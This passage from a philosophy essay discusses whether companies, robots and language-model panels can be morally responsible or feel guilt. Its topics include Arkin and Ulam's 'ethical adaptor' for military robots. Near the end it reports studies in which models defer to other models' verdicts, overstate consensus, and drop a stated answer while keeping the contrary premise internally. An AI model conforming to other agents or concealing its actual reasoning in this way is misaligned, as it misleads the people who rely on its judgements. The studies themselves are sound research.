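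Mikko Salmela objects that people cannot make themselves feel something by agreeing to feel it. If Acme's staff all promised to feel remorse by Monday, they might try their best and still feel nothing. They could agree to do things that tend to produce remorse, such as visiting the families downstream, but they still could not promise to feel it. Bennett Helm's version is less vulnerable to this objection because it starts from what the members of a group already care about together.

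Björnsson and Hess object instead that most employees of a large company have simply taken a job and aren't jointly committed to its beliefs or aims. They also think Wringe's proposal describes how a remorseful group behaves but leaves out what drives the behaviour.

The staff may not be feeling guilt, either. Yang argues in *How Is Vicarious Feeling Possible?* that guilt is tied to personal responsibility, and that feelings about a harm done by one's group are better understood as vicarious attitudes such as indignation. On this view, an Acme receptionist who is upset about the river feels indignation at Acme rather than guilt on its behalf. That seems right for her, but less so for an engineer who has worked there for thirty years and sincerely says "we did this".

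Even if the engineer does feel guilty, Tollefsen admits that this is not quite the same as the company feeling guilty. An example in Knudsen's *Groups and Second-Person Competence* (2025) shows the difference. Someone writes on a company's Facebook page that it owes him an apology. He might appreciate apologies from individual employees, but they would not satisfy his demand. The company would have to address it through its own decision-making.

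Knudsen is mainly interested in looser groups, such as a family or some strangers on a beach. He holds that a group can be accountable only if it is capable of sympathy and of attitudes like guilt towards itself. He thinks a group has a capacity of its own only if the relations between its members are essential to how they exercise it. By that standard, a hundred Acme employees each feeling guilty on their own would not amount to guilt on Acme's part. Acme would come closer to guilt if one person's remorse made the others reconsider, and they then changed together how they ran the plant.

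In *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, Collins tries to tie the members' feelings more closely to the company's commitments. She thinks blameworthiness requires the capacity for "moral self-awareness", a felt awareness that one has done, is doing or will do wrong. A group has this awareness when a member is aware that "this first-personal agent", meaning the group, did wrong. The member must have this awareness because of her role, within its limits, and while performing it and adopting the group's point of view.

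Collins gives the example of a university that drops in the international rankings. A lecturer who privately doesn't care about rankings may still feel humiliated at work, because the university's culture expects it of her. Collins argues that this humiliation belongs to the university, even though it occurs in the lecturer. Ordinary hunger at work doesn't belong to the university in this way, since few jobs come with expectations about how often people should eat. Similarly, if Acme's environmental officer feels remorse while writing to the families downstream, thinking "we did this", that remorse could be Acme's.

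One might object that only the officer feels anything, so the remorse is hers. Collins agrees that the officer is the only one who feels it. But she thinks the emotion also consists of attitudes that come from the company, and that it can no more be reduced to the officer's feeling than a cake can be reduced to one of its ingredients. Someone who wants Acme itself to feel sorry might still be dissatisfied, because the only feeling is the officer's.

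Collins accepts the view's awkward implication that if groups can be humiliated, they may have some moral rights of their own, such as a right not to be humiliated for no reason. But she doubts that such emotions could give a company a right to vote.

### Concern without guilt

A company might be able to show the right or wrong sort of concern for people without having anything like guilt. Hindriks and de Haan's *In Praise of Collective Agents*, as summarised on the University of Vienna's *Publications* page, argues that a group can deserve praise when none of its members does. Praise requires an appropriate moral motive. They hold that a group can have such a motive even if its members lack it, and they develop an account of "corporate moral concern" to explain how. Suppose Acme cleans the river because its policies put the residents' health first, while the people who do the work care only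 about their wages. Acme might then deserve praise even though the workers do not. If that is possible, it is hard to see why a company could not also show disregard that none of its members feels.

De Haan's own account of moral agency requires a group to have reliable moral understanding, but not feeling. If a technician at Acme sees that the design is dangerous and her warning is passed up to the board, the company can gain moral knowledge it would otherwise lack. But if the warning got through only because she happened to share a lift with a director, Acme would have been lucky, and that would not give it the ability to acquire such knowledge.

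In another paper on the University of Vienna list, de Haan develops the objection that philosophers apply theories about individuals to groups unchanged. He would start with individuals, and he thinks it is worse for a theory to get them wrong than to get groups wrong, but he wants cases about groups to help shape the theory. His objection bears on whether responsibility requires consciousness. Every human being we hold responsible is conscious, so a theory based only on human beings could easily make consciousness a condition without any argument for it.

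### Whether an unfelt equivalent is enough

Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, argues that phenomenal consciousness matters to moral responsibility. He grants companies two of Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility, attributability and answerability, but denies them the third, accountability. An accountable company would be a fit target for the anger people feel when someone slights them.

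Baddorf discusses the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand plane into Mount Erebus, which killed everyone on board. By his account, the pilot did not know that the autopilot's route had changed, and it was nobody's particular job to tell him. Investigators concluded that neither the staff on duty nor the people who had designed this informal system could be held responsible. If Baddorf is right, the families could strongly disapprove of how the airline ran its briefings, but it would be a mistake for them to resent the airline itself.

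His first argument is about what this kind of anger aims at. Following Shoemaker, he thinks that people who are angry at a slight want more than an apology and better behaviour. They also want the offender to feel something of what it was like to be slighted. A company feels nothing, so it can never give them that.

Baddorf also argues that Acme's equivalent of guilt is not distinctively moral. He imagines a gym teacher who embarrasses pupils in front of the class so that they notice how badly they played, apologise to their teammates and do better. The embarrassment directs their attention and motivates them, the two functions Russell assigns to moral emotion, but nobody has done anything morally wrong.

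The example shows that other states can serve those two functions. But a pupil who let in five goals need not believe that he showed his teammates too little regard, and that belief is the first feature on Björnsson and Hess's list. A company that had the belief as well as the motive and the attention would be in a state that was about a moral wrong. It still would not know what the slight felt like, but this matters only if anger has to aim at giving the offender that knowledge. Some victims want the offender to suffer as they did, while others mainly want him to admit that they mattered. As Piovarchy argued about guilt, what would satisfy blame need not be what makes blame appropriate.

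The second argument begins with Baddorf's claim that conscious states are about things in their own right, while everything else is about things only through its relation to conscious states. The words on this page, for example, are about guilt only because of their relation to conscious minds. For a company's records and positions, he adopts Uriah Kriegel's view that they have content because an ideal observer would find it useful to interpret them that way. Acme's belief that it polluted the river would then depend on how someone else would interpret Acme. But an agent is not accountable merely because it would be useful to treat it as accountable, so he concludes that states of this kind cannot be what accountability requires.

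Philosophers who think that content comes from causal relations will reject the first step. Those who accept it can still point out that the observer would attribute the belief to Acme because the board voted for it and the staff act on it, and that both would be true if nobody were observing. Baddorf considers grounding the content directly in such facts, but prefers the observer's judgement mainly because it gives a simpler explanation. Simplicity is a weak basis for deciding whom people may resent. The argument also has little force against readers of Strawson who think that being responsible depends on other people's fitting attitudes.

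Collins reaches a similar requirement by considering machines. She argues that complex machines can already meet List and Pettit's three conditions for responsibility but are not blameworthy, so a condition must be missing. She thinks it is sentience, the capacity for experience. But her argument starts from the claim that no present-day machine is blameworthy, and someone still wondering whether the discharge system could be blameworthy can't assume that. There may also be other explanations for why a machine isn't blameworthy, since the discharge system arguably fails the condition about moral judgement before the question of feeling comes up.

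She can draw on three arguments that don't assume the answer. Robert Sparrow, writing about military robots, holds that punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer. Other philosophers hold that blame is meant to make its target feel remorse. Shoemaker has argued that people can blame only those they could forgive, and can forgive only those capable of sincere remorse. All three arguments concern what should happen after a wrong. The argument about forgiveness seems the strongest, because it would be odd to blame anyone if the blame could never end in forgiveness. But it works only if sincere remorse is a feeling, and a functionalist will say that Acme's remorse is sincere if it isn't strategic.

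The functionalists' main reply separates what consciousness does from how it feels. Consciousness may bring together information from many sources and make it available throughout the mind, and responsibility may well require that. Companies can do this without experience, by circulating reports among the board, the managers and the departments. Björnsson and Hess say that once a company has this ability, along with a direct motive and a sensitivity to moral facts, the sceptic must explain why the feeling itself is also necessary.

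A sceptic might reasonably refuse to say what role a feeling plays, since the question already assumes that only roles matter. If the man who stole his neighbour's morphine turned out to be a philosophical zombie, which behaves and processes information exactly as a person does but has no experience, some people would lose their resentment, as if they had been shouting at a recording. Others would still blame him, saying that he knew about her pain and took the bottle anyway. The functionalist cannot show that the first reaction is a mistake without assuming functionalism. But the sceptic also needs more than that reaction to show that feeling can determine who is accountable while making no difference to anything they do.

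A few philosophers avoid the choice by arguing that groups may be conscious. *What it might be like to be a group agent* defends the idea partly because accountability might require consciousness. Baddorf had already argued that if companies were conscious, we would have reason not to injure them in case it hurt them, though no one treats companies that way. He also relies on a strong intuition that companies feel nothing, but *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?* (2010) reports that this intuition is partly specific to certain cultures.

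Even if an unfelt equivalent of guilt is enough, Acme's does not come from parts that lack moral emotions. Its board may feel no guilt about the river, but the company relies on people who know what guilt is, and Björnsson and Hess suggest hiring some who understand it especially well. The discharge system has no such people. It cannot take the position that it was at fault for the woman's fall, and it has no policy that such a finding would trigger.

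The hospital has a board and policies. It could accept that it relied on a system that took no account of patients' fears, compensate the woman, and give a nurse the authority to stop a discharge. If it did this because it had wronged her, and kept the nurse in that role after the newspapers stopped covering the case, it might have the moral equivalent of guilt, and the discharge system would be one of the things it had to put right.

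## Machines with a component that computes guilt

*An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a design, with a working prototype, that gives a military robot a number called guilt. As the number rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. Arkin and Ulam suggested that similar methods might suit robots that look after old people.

If that number is a reactive attitude, step 3 of the argument about the hospital's discharge system is false of this robot.

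### How the ethical adaptor works

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) explain how the adaptor fits into the rest of the robot. Another component, the ethical governor, checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of the mission. In one simulation, it stops a drone from firing on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counts as a protected cultural site. The adaptor deals with attacks that the governor allowed but that went worse than expected.

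Before the robot fires, it estimates how many civilians and friendly soldiers will die and how much damage it will do to civilian buildings. Afterwards it estimates the actual harm, using its own sensors and reports from people on the ground. If any kind of harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the guilt number goes up. Criticism from a human operator can also raise it.

The size of the increase comes from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck, which predicts how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. Arkin and colleagues use the same expression to calculate an amount of guilt instead of a probability:

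guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* is the guilt-inducing power of what happened. The robot calculates it by multiplying each kind of harm by a weight and adding up the results, along with any criticism from operators. *θ* is a threshold that somebody sets before the mission. The factor *a* lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for more important missions, so the same deaths produce less guilt on those missions.

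The researchers tested the adaptor on a simulated unmanned helicopter with guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. The helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. Two civilians die and the blast badly damages a building nearby. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75, and the calculation goes as follows (the threshold and operators' criticism play no part in it):

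| Harm | Amount | Weight | Guilt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly deaths | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| Civilian deaths | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Civilian deaths beyond what the target justified | 1 | 50 | 37.5 |
| Damage to buildings beyond what the target justified | 1 | 25 | 18.75 |
| Total | | | 57.75 |

The 1s in the last two rows of harm mean the robot's estimate was off by one grade, so they aren't counts of deaths or buildings.

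A total of 57.75 is above the threshold for bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and again kills civilians whose deaths it had not predicted. The number reaches its maximum of 100, so the adaptor disables every weapon. The helicopter can still do reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until people review the mission or an operator overrides the adaptor.

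The test showed that the program worked as designed, but not whether the adaptor would save civilians in a war. Arkin and colleagues say they chose the figures arbitrarily to demonstrate the idea. They had also planned a review after each mission that might add new prohibitions to the robot's rules, but had not built that part.

Arkin continued to work on moral emotions in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019), which describes a project on how a robot should choose when ethical theories recommend different actions. A more recent paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, proposes scoring a weapon on its compliance with the laws of war, with extra credit for things like honour and the effort to spare civilians. The score doesn't include guilt, so a weapon could do well without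 any equivalent of it.

### What the number measures

Arkin and colleagues say in a footnote that the robot does not experience guilt as a person might. Björnsson and Hess argued that a company's contrition can be sincere although the company feels nothing, so for them this would not settle whether the robot can be morally responsible. They would ask whether the number computed by its guilt component has the same function as guilt in a moral agent.

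The adaptor, the component that computes guilt, does some of what guilt does. The robot checks what its attack did, which is a limited form of attending to one's fault, and then behaves less destructively. The adaptor makes this change directly, by disabling the bombs whether or not this helps the mission. In that respect, the robot does better than the chemical company Acme, whose board could repeal its policy of making amends once the policy became expensive.

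Guilt also involves a belief that one did harm through ill will or too little regard for others, and nothing in the adaptor corresponds to this belief. Of the 57.75 points, only 1.5 come from the two deaths themselves. If the robot had predicted the same deaths and damage, and the target had been important enough to justify them, the attack would have added at most 1.5 points. So the total mainly measures how far the results exceeded what the planners were prepared to accept.

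Arkin and colleagues intend the robot to accumulate guilt only for effects it did not intend. For a follower of Strawson this is almost backwards, because "I didn't mean to" is normally an excuse. The nearest human case is the driver who kills a child through no fault of his own and feels terrible. The adaptor does not distinguish such bad luck from carelessness, which people do feel guilty about and which could describe a robot that goes on bombing after a bad estimate. It adds the same number of points whether the robot ignored a family in the building or the family walked in a second before the bomb hit.

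The robot also cannot make amends. Nothing it does during a mission can lower the number. Arkin and colleagues mention another model, by Amodio and others, that is closer to ordinary guilt in this respect. In that model, an agent that realizes it has wronged someone becomes less inclined to deal with that person until it has a chance to repair the harm, and then becomes more inclined to. Its guilt concerns a particular victim, whereas the helicopter's number would be the same whoever the two civilians were. The robot also keeps no record of them that could lead to an apology.

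The adaptor works much like penalty points on a driving licence. A driver who gets enough points for offences has to stop driving for a while. The points make the roads safer, and they work equally well whether or not the driver is sorry.

Suppose the hospital added such a module to its discharge system. The harm model had given the woman who fell a 4 per cent chance of serious harm. One fall is consistent with that estimate, so the module might add nothing. If many more patients fell than the model predicted, the module could lower the threshold from 5 per cent to 3 per cent. The system would then send fewer people home, but it still would not use the nurse's note about the woman's fear.

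Engineers could build something closer to what Björnsson and Hess describe. After a patient came to harm, the system might search her file for information it had failed to use and find the nurse's note. It might then record that it had given her too little consideration, look for similar notes in other patients' files, and send the daughter an account of what went wrong. A functionalist would find it harder to deny that this system had an equivalent of guilt, though these additions would not persuade someone who thinks guilt has to be felt.

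### Whether the number belongs to the whole robot

Having the guilt number in one module does not prevent the whole machine from being guilty. Human guilt also depends on some parts of the body more than others. The patients who lost most of their capacity for guilt had damage to one region of the brain, but nobody thinks that the region, rather than the patient, used to feel the guilt. Similarly, a car runs out of fuel and stops when one part of it, the tank, is empty.

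By this standard the number belongs to the robot, because the whole robot can no longer drop bombs. But the number has very little effect on anything else the robot does. In the design, a high number does not make the robot choose different targets or stay further from houses, and it does not correct the method of estimating harm, even though a bad estimate raised the number. By contrast, a woman who feels guilty about hurting a friend may reread her old messages, notice that she has been short with other people too, and find it hard to enjoy her dinner.

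So the adaptor gives the robot a state of its own, but that state is a poor candidate for guilt. The third step of the argument, that the parts have no reactive attitudes, is therefore as plausible as before.

### Machines without ordinary human emotions

Smith and Vickers would exempt the robot from blame for a more general reason. They think a member of the moral community must be able to have reactive attitudes, understand other people's attitudes as demands for a certain kind of treatment, and respond to them. They take this list from Hieronymi's reading of Strawson, according to which the capacities people ordinarily have determine what they can expect of each other.

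They distinguish "weak" AI, which may imitate human behaviour perfectly but has no inner life, from "strong" AI, which behaves like a normal person and has one. They think resenting a weak AI is a mistake, like blaming a coffee table for a bruised knee. A strong AI with the usual emotions could be responsible, because being made of code would make no moral difference.

Much of this follows from the definitions. If a weak AI by definition has no will, it cannot show ill will. Deciding which machines are weak is harder. The two categories also leave out machines that have an inner life but behave quite unlike people.

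Smith and Vickers consider the objection that weak AI may become so common in moral decisions that its capacities become the ordinary ones. They reply that if most people were three or younger, it would still be wrong to blame a three-year-old for murder. That is surely right, but it suggests that the most common capacities don't set the standard after all, since in that world they would be a toddler's. Smith and Vickers use normal human beings as the model for membership, so they still need to explain why something that differs from the model, as a company does, should be exempt for lacking human emotions in particular.

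They also consider the objection that nobody could tell a strong AI from a very good imitation. They reply that people hold each other responsible without being able to look inside each other's minds. They recommend a stricter rule for machines, taken from research on octopuses: ascribe a humanlike capacity only if nothing else explains the behaviour.

The ethical adaptor plainly fails this test, since a few multiplications explain everything it does. A language model that apologises for a mistake is a less clear case, but its training on many human apologies is another explanation for its words. The test may be too strict, because people who build a machine can nearly always explain its behaviour in some other way, and a brain scientist might one day do the same for human behaviour.

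Researchers can search inside a language model for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept, then strengthen or weaken a pattern to see how the model's output changes. Suppose one pattern became active when the model read about someone who had betrayed a friend, and strengthening it made the model apologise more. This pattern would have come from training and would affect what the model did, so, unlike Arkin and Ulam's number, it would have more than an engineer's label to connect it to guilt.

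But a novelist can use the concept of guilt to write about a murderer without feeling guilty. The pattern might likewise represent the guilt of a character in the text or of the person typing, not the model's own. It would be better evidence of a functional equivalent of guilt if it became active after the model's own mistakes and made the model correct them unprompted. Even this would show only what activates the pattern and what the pattern causes, not whether the model feels anything.

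### Loving a machine and resenting it

Antill (2024) argues in *Robots and reactive attitudes* that a machine does not have to be conscious to have moral status. He argues that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might be a fitting object of reactive attitudes such as love even if it is not conscious, and that it would then also be a fitting object of moral concern.

If Antill is right, some reactive attitudes do not require a target that can feel. That removes one general reason for exempting machines. But Antill is concerned with what people might owe a machine, and a machine could matter morally without being to blame for anything. Parents love a newborn baby, for example, though they cannot reasonably resent it. Some kinds of love are also compatible with Strawson's objective attitude.

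Love between adults is a better basis for an argument about blame. A man who loves his wife is usually grateful when she is kind to him and hurt when she is not. If someone could fittingly love a machine in that way, it would be odd to insist that they could never fittingly resent it. Anyone who uses Antill's argument to defend blaming machines would have to show that machines are fitting objects of this kind of love, not just the kind people feel for babies.

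### Holding a machine responsible

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Daniel Tigard develops the view that the practice of holding others responsible comes before their being responsible, and he looks for forms of this practice that could extend to machines.

One way to hold a machine responsible is to sanction it or correct its behaviour. Tigard notes that courts fine companies even though it is implausible that a company will respond as a remorseful person would. He adds that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI that has become more intelligent than people in general. The ethical adaptor in effect sanctions the robot automatically when it disables the robot's weapons.

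However, retraining a model or locking up its bombs could be a purely objective response, like one people might have to a dangerous dog. Tigard accepts that his ways of holding machines responsible will differ from the robust kind of responsibility that people have. He also acknowledges R. Jay Wallace's criticism that accounts based on the good effects of punishment fail to capture blame. So a hospital can hold its discharge system responsible in Tigard's sense, but the daughter may still be wrong to resent it.

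Philosophers in this debate often mean different things by "responsible". *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that Solum and Sparrow mainly ask whether an AI could deserve punishment, while Kiener asks whether anyone has a duty to explain and justify what the AI did. A robot that cannot suffer might be unable to deserve punishment, but its actions might still express something about it.

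*Owning Decisions* uses Shoemaker's distinction between accountability and attributability to separate these issues. It would be unfair to hold an agent accountable unless it knew what it was doing and had control over it. The simulated helicopter controls its weapons and estimates what they will do, but this falls far short of understanding what it means for two people to die. Attributability would require its second attack to express something about the helicopter itself, which is also doubtful, because people decided for it what to count as a reason.

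The helicopter does a little better at giving explanations. It could report that it can no longer use its bombs because its guilt level has reached 57.75, and list the harms that contributed. *Should Care Robots Answer?* also includes sincerity and an orientation towards moral standards in its account of answerability. The helicopter could not explain why an unjustified death should add fifty times as much guilt as a justified one. Its designers chose that figure and have said it is arbitrary.

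### Values that someone else chose

Perhaps no machine can be responsible for acting on values its designers gave it. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that even if machines had the relevant kinds of control and knowledge, they would not seem to qualify as moral agents. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, thinks they lack the right sort of control.

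Courtenage holds that a responsible agent must know what it is doing, aim to do it and choose it freely. An intelligent machine may choose its actions, but its designers determined the beliefs and desires it bases the choice on. He compares the machine to a person whom somebody has secretly manipulated into wanting certain things. People usually excuse such a person, even if she did exactly what she wanted.

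This seems to excuse companies as well, since founders give them their aims and rules. Courtenage thinks companies are an exception because their ability to choose depends on the choices of their human members, who are free. A university's committees apply rules that somebody else wrote, but their members can use their own judgement about those rules. The safety committee's members could likewise decide to give more weight to injuries. The helicopter has no human members, and it cannot decide that a civilian's death should count for more than one point.

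The comparison with manipulation is not entirely convincing. A manipulated person normally had values of her own that the manipulator bypassed, whereas the helicopter had no earlier values. The values its designers gave it may be the only ones that could be its own, or it may have no values and merely carry out theirs. The comparison does not show which is correct, though the second seems much more plausible for a machine with four weights in a table.

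An attributionist would also ask why the origin of a value matters so much. Piovarchy blames ACME Co. even though its founders made it incapable of putting anything before profit. He could blame a machine in the same way, provided it really understood the harm and made a judgement about it.

People don't choose all of their own values either. Parents, teachers and genes shape a child's values before she can object. Courtenage allows that if designers gave a machine only very general and abstract aims, their influence might similarly be weak enough to leave it free, and it could then be responsible. He does not claim to know how weak that influence must be, or even that anyone could determine this.

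The line is especially hard to draw for language models. Their designers do not write down a weight for each kind of harm, and they often cannot predict what a model will say. But unpredictability is poor evidence of freedom, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable and has no freedom. Designers also choose the training material and reward some answers over others, which may influence the model strongly, though indirectly.

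A better guilt component would not overcome Courtenage's objection, because engineers would still have chosen what the machine felt guilty about, even if it noticed when it had wronged someone, cared about it in every functional sense and tried to put it right. Conversely, a machine that had somehow formed its own values but had no emotions might satisfy Courtenage and still be exempt from moral responsibility on Smith and Vickers's account.

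If the designers' choices excuse the machine, the designers may be responsible for what it does, at least where they could have foreseen it. Smith and Vickers think nobody is responsible if a machine without emotions causes harm that its makers could not have predicted, provided they were not negligent. Responsibility is easier to assign for the helicopter. Arkin and colleagues allow an operator to switch its weapons back on during the mission, however high the guilt number is, but only if the operator explicitly accepts responsibility and submits to an outside review.

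## Panels of language models that judge moral questions

Engineers often put a question to a panel of several language models. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), most of these panels reach an answer by majority vote, by discussion until the models agree, or by leaving the decision to a model that acts as judge. Researchers have also tested such panels on moral dilemmas, and their results bear on whether a panel's verdict is ever more than a count of the models' individual answers.

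### Copies of one model in discussion

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested six language models (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and QwQ) on moral dilemmas from psychology. Many of the dilemmas asked whether it is acceptable to harm one person for the sake of several others. In the solo condition, a model considered each dilemma alone and rated how acceptable the act was on a scale from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgement. Each copy then reflected privately and gave a final rating.

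Discussion made the copies more willing to accept the harm. Across all the dilemmas, the odds that a rating would fall above any given point on the scale were about 1.4 times as high in groups. For direct harm, such as pushing a man off a bridge, the odds were about 1.8 times as high in groups, but they didn't change significantly for indirect harm. The shift also varied by model, from 1.8 times for GPT-4.1 (significant only in groups of three) to 5.2 times for Gemma 3.

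Human groups shift in the same direction. One proposed explanation is that being in a group reduces stress and other negative feelings. That would fit the finding that the brain-damaged patients accepted more direct harm than healthy people did. It is hard to see how this could explain the models' shift, since a copy presumably has no more guilt or stress when it answers alone than in a group. So a panel can become readier to accept harm without its members losing any feelings.

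The shift is better established than any explanation of why it happens. Keshmirian and colleagues looked for other explanations and found different patterns in different models. In human groups, according to a study they cite, the shift comes only from greater sensitivity to consequences. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when breaking it had the best consequences. Groups of Llama 3.3 did too, but they also became more favourable to some decisions with the worst consequences, which utilitarian reasoning would not support. Keshmirian and colleagues write that the copies gave more equal weight to everyone's interests after discussion, but their figures for each model, read as labelled, show that this impartiality fell significantly in three models and rose significantly in none.

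Being in a group may not have caused the shift. The copies in a group wrote and read several rounds of argument, and a single model might also have shifted if it had reconsidered its own answer six times. The discussion changed the members' judgements, as it might in a human committee, but the experiment did not use a rule to combine their final ratings into one verdict, so the panel had no judgement apart from theirs.

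### Verdicts that depend on who answers first

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose the posts that had most divided human commenters. A model could find the poster at fault, the poster not at fault, everyone at fault or no one at fault, or it could ask for more information. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

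When two models answered at the same time, they agreed immediately in 53 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the pair, and still disagreed after four rounds in 9 to 17 per cent. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1 per cent of its debates with Claude and in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini. Gemini changed its own verdict in 41 per cent of those 1,000 debates.

GPT-4.1 behaved very differently when the models answered in turn. When Claude went first, GPT-4.1 immediately agreed with it in nearly 90 per cent of cases, but Claude immediately agreed in only about 40 per cent when GPT-4.1 went first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that separates a tendency to repeat one's own verdict from a tendency to copy other models' verdicts. Each time GPT-4.1 had already seen a verdict in the current round, its odds of giving the same verdict rose by a factor of 9.2.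 The factor was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, so Claude hardly copied at all.

Whether GPT-4.1 yielded to another model depended heavily on whether it had already committed to a verdict. This looks more like a response to verdicts than to the reasons for them. Models that came to agree on a verdict also came to cite more of the same values, such as personal autonomy or empathy, which is some evidence that they do respond to reasons. But a model might adopt the reasons because it has adopted the verdict.

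Whoever sets the speaking order can therefore influence the outcome without having a view on the dispute, like the person who assigned the premises in the distributed version of the safety committee. In debates among all three models, GPT-4.1 steered more than 70 per cent of cases towards clearing the author when it went first and Claude went last. The effect disappeared when Claude went second. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, and they acknowledge that newer models have overtaken the ones they used. The exact percentages may not carry over, but designers have good reason to check whether speaking order matters on their own panels.

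Agreement among models can be misleading too. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, replacing each person with a language model that started from that person's initial answer. The models reached full agreement more often than the people had, by 34 to 44 percentage points, even when Shao compared only groups with similar participation. On a version of the puzzle whose answer they could not have memorised, models in reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

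*Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that some models that changed their answers to match a unanimous majority still represented the premise behind their original answer in their internal activity, though they no longer stated it. In the Qwen family of models, strengthening that representation restored the original answer. Neither experiment used moral questions. If the same happens with moral questions, a panel could unanimously judge an act permissible while some members still represented a premise for the opposite verdict.

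Discussion also seems to help less with moral questions than with others. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes 1,980 discussions, each among five models, on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The models matched humans in discussion quality, but an index of how well they reasoned together rose only slightly, and mostly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones.

### A panel in which no model judges the act

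In the debates about Reddit posts, every model judged the dispute for itself. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), one model decides a dilemma after receiving input from three others, so the final verdict belongs to that model. Engineers can also divide a moral question so that no model judges it.

Suppose a hospital uses a panel to decide whether nurses may strap a patient to his bed. Mr Ellis is 81, has just had a hip operation and keeps trying to get up in the night. Three language models each receive one question and only the documents they need to answer it:

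| Model | What it reads | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | his age, weight and injury statistics for the belt | Is serious injury unlikely? | yes |
| Consent | the forms in his file | Has he, or someone entitled to decide for him, agreed? | yes, his son signed |
| Necessity | tonight's staff list and equipment | Is this the only way to keep him in bed? | yes |

A short program prints "permissible" if all three answers are yes, and it does so here.

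None of the models has judged it permissible to strap Mr Ellis down. The harm model assessed only injuries, the consent model only signatures and the necessity model only alternatives. Any of them might reject the act if given the full case. The necessity model, for example, might reject short staffing as a reason to tie up a frightened man. The program hasn't judged the act either. It compares the three answers with a rule and prints whatever text an engineer specified for that result.

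*Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) notes that when an ordinary committee votes on premises, a minority of its members may still draw the conclusion themselves. No member of the restraint panel draws the conclusion.

So the parts lack moral judgement as well as guilt. This makes it harder to defend the fourth step of the argument against blaming such systems, which is that the procedure cannot produce what the parts lack. If the panel really has judged the act permissible, the procedure has produced a moral judgement that no part made, and the argument can be saved only by a reason why guilt in particular cannot be produced this way. If the panel has judged nothing and the program has merely printed a word, the system fails List and Pettit's condition about moral judgement, whether or not it could feel guilt. The discharge system may fail that condition too.

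The second description seems more accurate for this panel. The safety committee had to make its new decisions consistent with its old ones, but the restraint panel keeps no record of Mr Ellis and could not defend its verdict to his son. A panel that kept such records and answered for its verdicts would have a better claim to be judging. That claim also depends on how the questions are worded. Looking for a signature is clerical work, but deciding whether a son may consent to the restraint on his confused father's behalf is already part of a moral judgement.

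### List's parallel between groups and machines

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that companies and AI systems raise similar questions about responsibility because both can be agents without being human. He defines an intentional agent as something that has beliefs and goals and can act on its beliefs to pursue its goals. A belief here is any state that represents the world as it is, and a goal is any state that represents the world as the agent would like it to be, whether or not these states are conscious. An agent can therefore have biological, electronic or social "hardware", and List suggests that a company is a kind of AI system whose hardware is social.

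Once a group's procedure is fixed, its attitudes can't change unless some member's attitudes do, a relation philosophers call supervenience. The impossibility theorems show that supervenience does not make a group's attitudes reducible to its members' attitudes in any simple way. This helps to answer the worry that a group's decisions are really those of its members, and the similar worry a sceptic might raise that a machine's decisions are really those of the people who made it.

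In a footnote, List accepts a referee's point that no such theorem supports the claim about AI. He thinks he doesn't need one, because an AI system's attitudes do not supervene on human attitudes. Designers and operators only cause the system to be as it is. Similarly, parents help make their children who they are, but an adult's decisions are not her parents' decisions. This answers the worry about reduction, but it doesn't show that the system has attitudes at all, since a thermostat's states don't supervene on its designer's attitudes either.

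List compares a machine with the people around it, but when the machine consists of several models, we can also compare it with its parts. The models' answers and the rule that combines them do determine the panel's verdicts, so the worry about reduction returns, and the theorems seem to apply again. List does not draw this inference in his 2021 paper or in a later one with Franz Dietrich.

The later paper does supply part of the case for it. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as one instance of their problem, and they extend the earlier results from yes-or-no questions to numbers. Their example involves economic forecasts, but the same thing could happen if three models judged whether a patient could go home:

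| | Chance of a fall | Days in hospital after a fall | Expected days in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 20 | 2.0 |
| Model 2 | 4% | 60 | 2.4 |
| Model 3 | 5% | 30 | 1.5 |
| Median | 5% | 30 | 2.0 |

Each model multiplies correctly, but multiplying the median chance by the median number of days gives 5 per cent of 30 days, or 1.5 days, while the median of the models' own results is 2.0. Suppose the hospital discharges patients when the expected figure is below 1.8 days. A premise-based panel, which multiplies the two medians, will send the patient home, although two of the three models would keep her in.

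Dietrich and List prove another impossibility theorem for cases where three or more questions are connected in this way. Like List and Pettit, they ask that a rule accept any consistent answers, give consistent answers itself and treat all members alike. In place of systematicity, they have three conditions:

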